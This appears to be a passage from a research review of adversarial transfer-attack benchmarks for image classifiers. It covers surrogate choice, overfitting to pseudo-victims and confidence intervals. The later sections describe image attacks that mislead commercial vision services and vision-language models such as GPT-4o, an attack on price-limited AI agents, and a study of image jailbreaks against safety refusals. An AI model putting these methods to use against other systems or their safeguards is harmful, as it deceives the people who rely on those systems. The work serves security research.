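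The table shows the published rates from a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged over each type of victim. IR penalises interactions between regions of the perturbation, and TI smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts.

| Attack | Three convolutional | Seven transformers | Four spiking | Three dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 80.0 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 23.3 |
| SGM | 70.8 | 16.3 | 68.7 | 23.6 |
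| DI | 68.4 | 9.5 | 66.5 | 23.5 |
| IR | 59.3 | 9.9 | 60.2 | 16.5 |
| Momentum | 52.2 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 20.1 |
| PGD | 34.0 | 3.4 | 45.4 | 8.4 |
| TI | 28.8 | 4.6 | 48.1 | 26.0 |

LinBP beats SGM by 9 points on convolutional victims but loses to it on all seven transformers. IR beats the momentum attack on convolutional networks and transformers but loses to it on the other two types of model. TI is the weakest attack on convolutional victims and the strongest on dynamic ones. Yu's group concludes that the ranking depends on the models and that many reported improvements are questionable.

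For the nine attacks that Yu's group ran from ResNet-50, the ranking on convolutional victims correlates with the ranking on transformers at 0.93, although the attacks succeed far less often on transformers. The correlation is 0.68 with spiking networks and 0.25 with dynamic networks. The last figure is low mostly because of TI, and leaving that attack out raises it to 0.79. A researcher who tested only on convolutional networks would have picked the wrong best attack for transformers, but would have ranked the nine attacks nearly correctly.

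TI's first place on the dynamic networks also depends on how those victims were set up. Yu's group used the confidence threshold at which most attacks, but not TI, do worst. A smoothed perturbation plausibly survives shrinking better than a fine-grained one. The pattern is similar in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where adding TI to MI-FGSM lowers average success on the seven undefended victims from 34.3% to 31.1% but raises success against the purifier DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%.

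Yu measures success by the fooling rate $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of images that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the victim. This can favor an attack that often fails on the surrogate, because those failures are left out of the denominator. IR fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 92.8% of images, while the momentum attack almost never fails. With VGG-16 as the victim, IR has a higher fooling rate than the momentum attack, 66.3% against 62.0%, but it fools both models on a slightly smaller share of all images, 61.6% against 61.9%.

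Other large comparisons define success differently. *BlackboxBench* (2023) counts the images on which the attack changes the victim's prediction, while Wang's group counts every wrong prediction. Rankings from different benchmarks can therefore differ slightly even when the attacks behave identically.

Yu's group also chose images that its seven surrogate models classify correctly. Those seven include none of the spiking or dynamic networks, so some of the attacks' apparent successes on these networks may be images the networks would misclassify without an attack. This would raise every attack's success rate on these networks without changing the ranking much.

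### The summary score can pick the winner

Yu and colleagues propose three stricter scores for the same experiments. They first combine all 18 models into one victim by averaging the models' outputs. The other two scores use the individual models. If $s_{im}$ is 1 when example $i$ fools model $m$ and 0 otherwise, then over $N$ examples they are

$$\text{count} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{18} s_{im}, \qquad \text{all} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{m=1}^{18} s_{im}$$

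Attacks can be ranked by the average number of models they fool or by the share of examples that fool every model. With ResNet-50 as the source model, SGM fools the combined victim on 21.6% of images, compared with 13.4% for LinBP. SGM also fools all 18 models more often, on 1.2% of images compared with 0.5%. But LinBP fools more models on average, 8.3 compared with 7.7. Judging by the individual rates, both counts include ResNet-50 itself. Which attack ranks higher depends on whether the attacker wants to fool many models or the most resistant ones.

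The best all-model score in the study is 5.6%, for DI from ViT-B, and Yu's group takes such low figures as confirmation that earlier work overestimated transfer. The low scores are weaker evidence for this than the rank changes. An attack can't fool all 18 models on more images than it fools the hardest one. SGM fools ViT-L on only 4.8% of images, so its all-model score couldn't be higher than that, however well it did on the other models. Also, few attackers need to fool every model at once.

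Yu's results may also help explain why SE fell in TA-Bench. With ViT-B as the surrogate, adding SE lowers success on Swin-B and ViT-L for all five base attacks, even though Yu's group says that SE improves transfer to all the models. On ViT-L, for example, PGD drops from 36.4% to 32.0%. TA-Bench's new victims include ViT-L and a large Swin, so some loss there would be unsurprising. The evidence is only suggestive, because SE's best result in TA-Bench came from DeiT-B and a different back-end.

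### New methods against old baselines

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks and found many cases where a recent attack did not beat the older ones it was said to improve on. Such cases should be rare if published rankings carry over to new models. Some arise because the attacks used different amounts of computation, as with AI-FGTM, but others remain in a fairer comparison.

DI, the oldest of the input transformations, averages 50.9% on the seven undefended victims. Three later ones built on the same momentum attack do much worse: MaskBlock averages 39.9%, ATTA 37.5% and LPM 36.7%. MaskBlock also does more computing per step than DI, because it hides different blocks of the image in turn and adds up the gradients.

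Other new methods roughly tie with old ones. AdaMSI-FGM, which replaces the usual sign step with an adaptive step size, averages 37.7%, against 37.6% for NI-FGSM, an early variant of MI-FGSM that computes the gradient one step ahead. PC-I-FGSM, which uses extra computation to predict where the image will move, averages 34.4%, against 34.3% for plain MI-FGSM. The new methods may have done better in their original papers because of different surrogates, victims or settings. The benchmark can't separate these causes, but it shows that the published gains were less general than they looked.

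Some newer attacks do much better, however. OPS, from 2025, averages 96.5% on the same seven victims, nearly twice DI's rate. MEF, a recent gradient-based attack, averages 86.7%. Small differences in tuning are unlikely to explain gaps this large, though extra computation may explain part of them.

A method that leads by a wide margin on one task can rank lower on another. The table compares the average success rates, in per cent, of OPS and Learn to Transform (L2T) from Wang and colleagues.

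| Test | OPS | L2T |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, seven undefended victims | 96.5 | 85.5 |
| Untargeted, five defences | 82.0 | 59.2 |
| Targeted, seven undefended victims | 23.7 | 77.6 |
| Targeted, five defences | 47.9 | 18.5 |

OPS beats L2T in both untargeted comparisons. In the targeted test, L2T wins by 54 points on undefended victims but loses by 29 on defended ones. Nearly all of L2T's success against the defences comes from HGD, where L2T reaches the target on 86.8% of images. Someone who needed a targeted attack could not use a single overall ranking to choose between the two.

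### Ensemble attacks

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated attacks that craft an example on several surrogates, query the victim, and use its outputs to adjust the attack, for example by giving some surrogates more weight. Because they query the victim, these aren't transfer attacks in the strict sense, but the choice of surrogates raises the same problem.

*TransferBench* covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The surrogates come from the victim's own architecture family in some settings and from different families in others, and some victims are robust. The original papers used between 3 and 20 surrogates, which makes their published success rates hard to compare. Brau and colleagues found that existing methods did worse than simple baselines in every scenario, and that robust victims were still an unsolved problem.

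Attacks had high success when the surrogates came from the victim's own family, and much lower success when other families were mixed in. Brau and colleagues conclude that the similarity between surrogates and victim explains most of the reported gains, and that algorithm design explains much less. Surrogate choice also matters a great deal in TA-Bench, where LinBP with the stronger back-end reduces the tuning models' accuracy to 18.8% when the surrogate is ConvNeXt-B, but only to 90.1% when it is EfficientNetV2-M.

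MoreBayesian, one of the attacks from TA-Bench, also does well as an ensemble method. In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues report that it averages 71.0% on the four transformers, compared with 54.4% for a plain average of four convolutional surrogates and 44.6% for LGV. In the targeted test, it averages 40.7%, compared with 0.6% for plain averaging. MoreBayesian therefore beats LGV on TA-Bench's tuning models, on TA-Bench's new victims and in a separate benchmark. This is better evidence that it outperforms LGV on new models than a larger lead in any one of these tests would be.

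The simplest baseline that Brau and colleagues tested in TransferBench kept equal weights on the surrogates and queried the victim only to check whether an example had worked. It did better than the methods that used the victim's answers to refine the attack.

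## Why gains shrink on held-out models

In TA-Bench, most attacks kept their rank on new victims but lost part of their gain. BETAK's average gain with PGD fell from 16.5 points on its pseudo-victims to 6.6 on the other models. The loss has four possible causes, and only two of them are overfitting to the pseudo-victims.

When a researcher tries many settings and keeps the best one, part of its measured gain is probably luck that won't carry over to new models. This is a form of overfitting, and an attack that uses a pseudo-victim's gradients can also overfit to that model. Even an untuned attack may gain less on held-out victims if they are harder to fool or less similar to the models the attacker used. Very easy victims can shrink a gain too, because if the baseline already fools a model 95% of the time, an attack can gain at most 5 points.

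Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, faced the same puzzle with images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, found that every classifier did worse on them, and split the drop into three parts. The same split works for gains. Let $G_P$ and $G_H$ be an attack's measured gains on the pseudo-victims and the held-out victims. Let $\Gamma_P$ and $\Gamma_H$ be the gains it would have on average over endless fresh models of each kind. Then

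$$G_P - G_H = (G_P - \Gamma_P) + (\Gamma_P - \Gamma_H) + (\Gamma_H - G_H)$$

The first bracket contains the overfitting, and the second contains the differences in similarity and difficulty. The third is chance, because the researcher tested only a few held-out victims. (With few pseudo-victims, the first bracket contains some ordinary chance as well.)

### The luck in a winning setting

Suppose a researcher tries $M$ settings that are all equally good, with a true average success rate of μ. Each setting's score on the pseudo-victims is μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. The researcher keeps the highest score, and its expected excess over the truth is

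$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j X_j\big] - \mu = s\, e_M, \qquad e_M = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_M)\big]$$

where $X_j$ is the score of setting $j$ and the $Z$'s are independent standard normal draws. The value of $e_M$ is 1.16 for 5 settings, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. On new models the winner's expected score is just μ, so the whole excess disappears.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In its illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero, but the highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

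For a transfer attack, most of the error comes from the choice of models, because a setting suits some models better than others and the researcher tests only a few. If these differences have a standard deviation of 5 points across models, the average over $n$ unrelated pseudo-victims has a standard error of $s = 5/\sqrt{n}$. The table gives the expected inflation in points.

| Settings tried | 1 pseudo-victim | 2 pseudo-victims | 4 pseudo-victims | 9 pseudo-victims |
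|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Choosing the best of 20 settings inflates the score by about 6.6 points with two pseudo-victims and by about 3.1 points with nine. The number of settings matters somewhat less than the number of pseudo-victims. Going from 5 settings to 20 raises the inflation by about 60%, while going from one pseudo-victim to four halves it.

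Testing on more images hardly helps. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, each victim's score has a further sampling error of 1.6 points, which raises the 6.6 to about 6.9 if those errors are independent. That figure falls only to 6.7 with 5,000 images and to 6.6 with unlimited images.

The 5-point spread is an assumption. Momentum's gains over I-FGSM varied by about that much across victims in the 2026 benchmark, but the difference between two values of one setting probably varies less from model to model than the difference between two attacks. With a spread of 2 points, the two figures would be 2.6 and 1.2.

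Settings are also rarely independent. A decay factor of 0.9 behaves much like one of 1.0, so if one of them suits Inception-v3, the other probably does too. If the errors of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the inflation becomes

$$s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\; e_M$$

because the part of the error that all settings share moves every score equally and can't affect which one wins. With ρ = 0.8, the 6.6 points fall to 3.0.

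Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured such similarity among 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For two equally accurate models, that means their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.6, enough to cut the inflation by more than a third.

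If the settings also differ in real quality, the search is worth doing even though the winning score is too high. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, with two pseudo-victims and 20 settings as before. The winner then scores 11.4 points above the average setting, of which 7.6 are real and 3.8 are luck. Real differences may also explain why the RFN setting that Gubri's group chose on validation models did so well on the test models, since success rates varied by more than 20 points across the values they tried.

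Whether luck inflates the gain depends on how the researcher tunes the baseline. If the baseline gets an equally large search over settings, luck raises both scores by about the same amount and roughly cancels out of the gain. If the baseline runs at one fixed setting, the gain includes all the luck from the new attack's search.

### When tuning does more than flatter

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that tuning can make a method worse, not just make it look better than it is. They compared two versions of a classifier on 13 data sets, one with a single scale parameter for all input features and one with a separate scale parameter for each feature. The second version can reproduce the first exactly, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse, but it did worse on most of the data sets. On heart-disease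 data, the second version had the better validation score after tuning but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, compared with 16.7% for the first. Tuning an attack with a dozen adjustable numbers on two pseudo-victims carries the same risk.

They also found that careless tuning doesn't favour all methods equally. Three classifiers were practically tied when tuned strictly, separately for each split of the data. When they retuned one with a common shortcut that reuses the same settings for every split, it beat the others by a statistically significant margin, although the classifier itself was no better. On the heart data, the shortcut improved the measured score by 1.0 point, while the three strict scores were within 0.14 points of one another. The shortcut raised scores most where the tuning was least reliable. Ranking attacks by their results on their own pseudo-victims could therefore favour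 those that overfit most, even if every attack follows the same protocol.

The formula for the luck in a winning setting assumes that the researcher lists the settings in advance. Many searches instead use earlier scores to choose what to try next, as PAS does when it tunes its gradient paths on VGG19. In *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn separated the effect of picking the winner from the effect of using earlier scores. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 data sets, with 250 trials per search and 100 repetitions. In random search, late proposals are no more overfitted than early ones, so any inflation comes from picking the winner. With Bayesian optimisation, later proposals fitted the validation data more closely, and this trend was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification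 data sets.

The models that Bayesian optimisation finally chose looked about 3 points more accurate than they were. On one data set, its choices were 1.1 times as overfitted as those of random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times as overfitted with 5,000. Adding examples reduced the overfitting due to luck much faster than the overfitting due to the search fitting the validation examples. Bayesian optimisation still found better models than random search, so these results support using a separate final test rather than avoiding clever searches.

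Attacks such as BETAK go further, using a pseudo-victim's gradients to adjust about 150,000 pixel values separately for every image. No simple formula gives the resulting inflation. Zhang and colleagues prove that many-step attacks generally transfer less well than single-step ones, and they trace this to models disagreeing about which wrong class comes second. The same disagreement may also cause the inflation. An attack that follows one model's gradients for many steps may push a photograph of a husky towards that model's runner-up, say a malamute, while another model's runner-up is a wolf. If so, using a few pseudo-victims helps because the attack has to fool several models at once, but it can still end up fitted to those models' runners-up.

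### Test sets have survived heavy reuse

Machine learning researchers have reused the same test images for many years with seemingly little damage, though in theory the damage could be large. Mania's group notes that with $k$ models fixed in advance and $n$ test images, the error from picking among them is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, but a simple strategy that uses earlier scores can raise it to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

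Recht and colleagues looked for that damage in their new test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152, for example, ranked 21st on both the old and the new ImageNet images. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Newer models therefore lost less accuracy than older ones, when they should have lost more if years of tuning had fitted models to the old images.

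Harder images are the more likely cause. Three ImageNet test sets, all correctly labelled and drawn from the same pool of photographs, differed only in how often human labellers had to agree that an image showed its class. Average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) makes a cleaner comparison, using contests on the competition platform Kaggle. Kaggle divides each hidden test set into a public part, used for running scores during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Most contests divide the data randomly, so the two parts are equally difficult. Across 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, the paper found little or no overfitting. Where the best submissions did look overfitted, the effect was typically less than one point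 of accuracy.

One exception is a contest to detect the Higgs boson, in which a team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and fell from first place to eighth on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows other competitions with large gaps between public and private scores. Overfitting is most likely when the test set is small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting after reporting about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks.

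The good record of image test sets is only partly reassuring for transfer attacks, which have few pseudo-victims. With 10,000 images and 80% accuracy, the error $s$ is 0.4 points, and choosing the best of 20 equally good models inflates its score by about 0.75 points. With two pseudo-victims, the inflation in the example above was 6.6 points. One of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A transfer benchmark with 5,000 images and seven victims has a similar structure.

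Shrinking gains are less alarming when the rankings survive. TA-Bench's order also held up almost completely, though the winner changed between two nearly tied attacks. Roelofs's group points out that noise alone can change the ranks when many scores are close. However, Recht and colleagues warn that a ranking can't reveal overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. A researcher can therefore trust a pseudo-victim ranking with wide margins much more than the size of the gains in it.

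### Telling the causes apart

The simplest check is to run the baseline on both groups of victims, using settings that weren't tuned on any of them. If its success rate is also lower on the held-out victims, they are harder to attack or less similar to the surrogate. In TA-Bench, plain I-FGSM did slightly worse on the held-out victims, so they were somewhat harder to attack regardless of tuning.

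That still leaves the question of how much a gain should shrink on harder victims. Percentage points are a poor scale for this, and log-odds are usually better. For a success rate $p$,

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the gain on this scale is the attack's logit minus the baseline's. An attack that multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 raises a 40% rate to 60%, a gain of 20 points. The same multiplication raises 5% to 10.6% and 90% to 95.3%, which are gains of less than 6 points. An attack can thus lose nearly three-quarters of its gain in points without having become any less effective in this sense.

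A model that Recht's group proposed for image classifiers gives some support for such a scale. In terms of attacks, let $a$ be an attack's strength, and let a victim's resistance vary from image to image with mean $m$ and standard deviation σ. The success rate is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a-m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After applying the inverse of Φ to two attacks' success rates, the difference between them doesn't depend on $m$, so a harder victim leaves the gain unchanged. Log-odds behave almost the same way except near 0 and 100%. The researchers present the model as an illustration and not as the true explanation, and the gain does shrink if σ is larger on the new victims.

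The table shows results from earlier sections on both scales. The TA-Bench figures use group averages, and the BETAK figures are averages of individual victims' log-odds gains.

| Attack | Gain on models used (points) | Gain on new models (points) | Share kept, in points | Share kept, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV on I-FGSM | 13.0 | 11.6 | 89% | 102% |
| MoreBayesian on I-FGSM | 24.4 | 21.8 | 89% | 100% |
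| RFA on I-FGSM | 40.3 | 26.0 | 65% | 78% |
| DRA on I-FGSM | 39.2 | 24.2 | 62% | 76% |
| MoreBayesian on the stronger back-end | 8.6 | 5.3 | 61% | 52% |
| BETAK with PGD | 16.5 | 6.6 | 40% | 49% |

When gains are measured in log-odds instead of percentage points, those of LGV and MoreBayesian on I-FGSM no longer shrink on held-out models, so harder victims could explain the whole loss. RFA and DRA still lose about a quarter of their gains. With the stronger back-end, MoreBayesian loses more of its gain in log-odds than in percentage points, which rules out a simple floor effect in that case. BETAK loses about half its gain on either scale.

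Comparing victims with similar baseline success avoids having to choose a scale. The baseline fooled the two pseudo-victims on 35% and 30% of images, and two held-out models, PNASNet and SENet, on 33% and 42%. BETAK's gain averaged 8.9 points on these two held-out models, compared with 6.6 on all seven. Differences in baseline success therefore account for about a quarter of the 9.8-point gap. The remaining 7.5 points almost exactly match the extra gain from the role swap, though with only two models on each side, the close agreement is partly luck.

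To test for lucky settings, the researcher runs the attack at both its default and its tuned settings. If tuning adds 8 points on the pseudo-victims but only 2 on the held-out victims, up to 6 of the 8 points may be due to luck. The defaults must not have been chosen on these pseudo-victims, or they will benefit from the same luck. A gap can also appear because the best setting differs between kinds of model. To separate the two causes, the researcher can choose the setting on half the pseudo-victims and score it on the other half. If both halves contain the same kinds of model, a drop from the first half to the second is mostly due to luck.

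Rotating the models' roles, as in BETAK's role swap, tests for direct optimisation. The settings should stay fixed during the rotation, because if the researcher retunes in every round, the difference will also include chance effects of the new settings.

Similarity is the hardest cause to isolate. Suya and colleagues write that transfer depends on how closely the attacker's models resemble the target, especially near the relevant decision boundaries, which an outsider can't observe. In practice, testers can compare held-out victims that resemble the pseudo-victims with ones that don't, choosing models with similar baseline success. If the gain holds on held-out relatives of the pseudo-victims and shrinks only on other architecture families, dissimilarity is a better explanation than overfitting to particular models.

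### Intervals for images and models together

A published standard error usually covers only the choice of images. To cover the choice of victims as well, let $d_{iv}$ be the gain on image $i$ and victim $v$, which is 1 if only the new attack succeeds, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ images and $V$ unrelated victims, the variance of the average gain is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NV}$$

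where $\sigma_V$ is the spread between victims, $\sigma_I$ the spread between images, and $\sigma_E$ what remains for each pair. Suppose these are 5, 25 and 35 points, with seven victims. With 5,000 images the standard error is 1.9 points. The two image terms alone would give 0.4.

Researchers can estimate such an interval by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw $V$ victims at random from the held-out list, allowing repeats. If several victims belong to one family, draw whole families instead.
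2. Draw $N$ images in the same way, and use the same draw for every victim and for both attacks.
3. Recompute the average gain, repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With few victims, this interval is too narrow. For seven it is about a quarter too short, and for two it is useless, because there are only three combinations to draw. An interval based on the t distribution is safer. BETAK's seven held-out gains with PGD average 6.6 points with a standard deviation of 2.1, which gives a 95% interval from 4.7 to 8.6. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats the victims as independent, but three of them are robust versions of the pseudo-victims' architectures. With two victims, the t interval would extend almost 13 standard errors on each side of the mean.

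No interval of this kind repairs a tuned score on pseudo-victims, since the luck in the score has already moved the centre.

Small private test sets also make results hard to interpret in other fields. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a benchmark for search systems and resamples its queries 1,000 times to test how stable the ranks are. The system that ranked first on the 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average on 45 private ones, depending on the measure, and its rank varied much more on the private set. With only 45 queries, a fall of that size is weak evidence of overfitting.

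A few held-out victims can show that an attack helps on some models other than its pseudo-victims. If the new attack were no better than the baseline, the chance of seven independent victims all showing a gain would be less than 1%. But the attack could still fail to help on many similar models. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of models where it fails is 35% after seven gains out of seven, and 22% after twelve out of twelve.

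Shrinkage is the difference between two averages, so its standard error is larger than that of either one. If gains vary by 5 points between models, the shrinkage from two pseudo-victims to seven held-out victims has a standard error of $5\sqrt{1/2 + 1/7}$, or about 4 points. A drop of 6 points could easily be due to chance. BETAK's gains vary by only about 2 points between held-out victims, which gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so its drop of 9.8 points is far too large to be due to chance.

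## Commercial and language models as held-out victims

A closed commercial service looks like the ideal held-out victim. The researcher doesn't know its architecture, training data or how it processes an image, and nobody outside the company can compute its gradients. Success on a service people use is also closer to what an attacker wants than success on a public copy of ResNet-152.

A commercial service can influence an attack even if its model is secret. Anyone with an account can send it images, study the answers, change the attack and try again. After a few rounds the service is a pseudo-victim, and readers can't tell whether the paper reports only the last round. If ten versions of an attack each have a true success rate of 50% and are each tested on a fresh set of 100 images, reporting only the best result would overstate that rate by about 7.7 percentage points on average, from luck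 with the images alone.

The service can also change. Amazon says its image-recognition service keeps learning from new data, so a baseline attack tested in March and a new attack tested in June may have targeted different versions of the model. A company may also put filters around the model, and an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the model. Closed services often return lists of labels or free text, so the researcher must decide what counts as a success.

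### Four commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings and used each to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images for object recognition. They made another 36,000 for classifying the gender of faces, which Google's service doesn't do.

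A service shown a baseball may return the labels "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", each with a confidence score, so Mao and colleagues reviewed each service's labels for the clean images and listed by hand which ones counted as correct for each of their ten object classes. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which give many of their labels low scores. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if no correct label remained.

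The table gives untargeted success rates for object recognition, in per cent. The first column averages all settings with a ResNet surrogate. The next two come from the study's regression, for a ResNet trained from scratch on unmodified images. The CW2 attack searches for the smallest change that fools the surrogate.

| Service | Average | CW2 | FGSM | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 18.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
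| Baidu | 19.3 | 14.9 | 26.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 25.4 |

CW2's changes are so small that they hardly transfer, which makes its column close to a test on clean images. Its 18.8% on Google probably consists mostly of photographs that the service already got wrong, or labelled with too little confidence. The study doesn't subtract such errors, so the averages overstate what the attacks achieved. Compared with CW2, FGSM adds 12 points. (The regression assumes that this difference is the same on every service.)

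For the last column, Mao's group randomly moved every pixel value up or down by a tenth of its range, redrawing the noise until it fooled the surrogate. This did better than FGSM on all four services. The comparison favours noise somewhat, because images on which noise fools a surrogate are probably easy to misread anyway. The result still suggests that much of the success at this budget comes from general damage to the picture. The group found that success correlated above 0.8 with the perturbation's overall size, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one value.

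Some laboratory findings held up, including that one-step attacks transfer better than their iterative versions. FGSM beat PGD by 7 points. FGSM also beat I-FGSM in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, beat both. Mao's group tested no momentum attack, so their advice to use FGSM covers only the nine attacks they tried.

Earlier laboratory work had favoured VGG surrogates and simple ones, but on the commercial services no architecture was best overall, and a medium depth sometimes worked better than a small or large one. VGG-16 beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 did no better than VGG-11. Pretraining made surrogates about 5 points more accurate but lowered untargeted success by 1.8 points. Earlier work had also found that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but the commercial services returned the surrogate's wrong label on 3 to 10%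 of images. This test is easier than a normal targeted attack because the "target" was whatever class the surrogate predicted, and the service could return the correct label as well.

The commercial setting may not explain all these differences. The surrogates, unlike those in most laboratory studies, learned only ten classes from about 500 images each. When Mao's group attacked a VGG-16 of their own, ResNet-34 was again a better surrogate than ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, so the depth result isn't specific to commercial services.

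The choice of service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in untargeted success on objects, more than anything the attacker controlled. The choice of attack accounted for another 24%. Part of the 64.5% reflects errors on clean inputs, but an average over four services clearly depends on which four are used.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers that a language model processes. Many attackers use CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to match pictures with captions, as their surrogate.

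Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind TA-Bench, report some of the highest success rates in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Their attack, M-Attack, alters a picture so that a model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. It exceeded 90% success on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They chose three CLIP models as surrogates for their different architectures and training data, a choice an attacker could make without access to any victim.

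M-Attack's design was less independent of the victims. The group noticed that when older attacks failed on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0, the models often gave vague answers such as "blurry" or "abstract". They designed M-Attack to put clearer detail into the perturbation, then tested it on the same three models and their relatives. By a strict standard, those three are pseudo-victims. Luck in the design process can't explain a 90% success rate, but the rate might be lower on a model that played no part in the design.

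*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) shows how a closed model can become a pseudo-victim. It describes an attack on AI agents that have to respect price limits, and compares sets of surrogates by their success on GPT-4o. Single surrogates reached 13% and 16%, a pair reached 41%, and larger sets reached 43% and 45%. The paper concludes that two strong surrogates give most of the benefit. That seems right for GPT-4o, but a transfer attacker couldn't have seen these figures. If the comparison decided which surrogates to use, the 45% is a tuning result. The paper calls the values descriptive and rounded, so the differences between 41%, 43% and 45% mean little.

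The same attack succeeded on 82% of tests against a CLIP encoder, 52% against EVA-CLIP, 45% against SigLIP and 39% against InternViT. Open victims can therefore be grouped by encoder, much as classifiers can be grouped by architecture. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the main surrogate is CLIP ViT-L/14, and two of the victims, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use that encoder. The attacker has full access to that part of both models, so they belong in a separate group. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use other encoders and are better tests of transfer. BLIP-2 is both a victim and the surrogate for the attacks that use a whole vision-language model, so its results for those attacks don't measure transfer. The closed victims are GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their encoders are secret, so outsiders can't tell how similar they are to the surrogate.

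In their study of robust defences, Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the encoder by keeping the rest of the system fixed. Attacks made with an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred poorly to robust encoders, even though the language model was the same. An attacker cannot isolate one component of a closed service in this way.

An attack that fools an old public classifier may still fail on a commercial system. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that every transfer attack it compared could fool a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but only the paper's own attack, which uses a single CLIP surrogate, worked on all the commercial services. These included the image searches of Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD. Because an image search returns many varied pictures, the paper defines a special success rate that isn't comparable with a misclassification rate. In a test with 100 images, this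 rate exceeded 40% on all four searches.

Judging free text is just as difficult. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the caption's CLIP similarity score falls below a threshold. With ALBEF, an older image-and-text model, as the surrogate, the new attack raised the success rate from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o. The paper also averages over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, so the result doesn't depend on a single one.

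A vague caption could pass this test because it may match the picture poorly without describing anything false. In the failed attacks that Li and colleagues examined, 45 to 76% of Gemini 2.0's answers were vague, depending on the attack, compared with 6 to 21% of GPT-4o's. M-Attack's scoring counts an attack as successful only if the answer matches the chosen picture, so it would count most such answers as failures. The same answers could therefore produce a high success rate in one paper and a low one in another.

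### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to make images that would each jailbreak many models on many requests. They used more than 40 open models and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

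The images always worked on the models used to make them, and kept working on requests the researchers had left out of the optimisation. They had little or no effect on other models. Using eight models together as surrogates didn't help, nor did using a surrogate with the same image encoder or language model as the victim.

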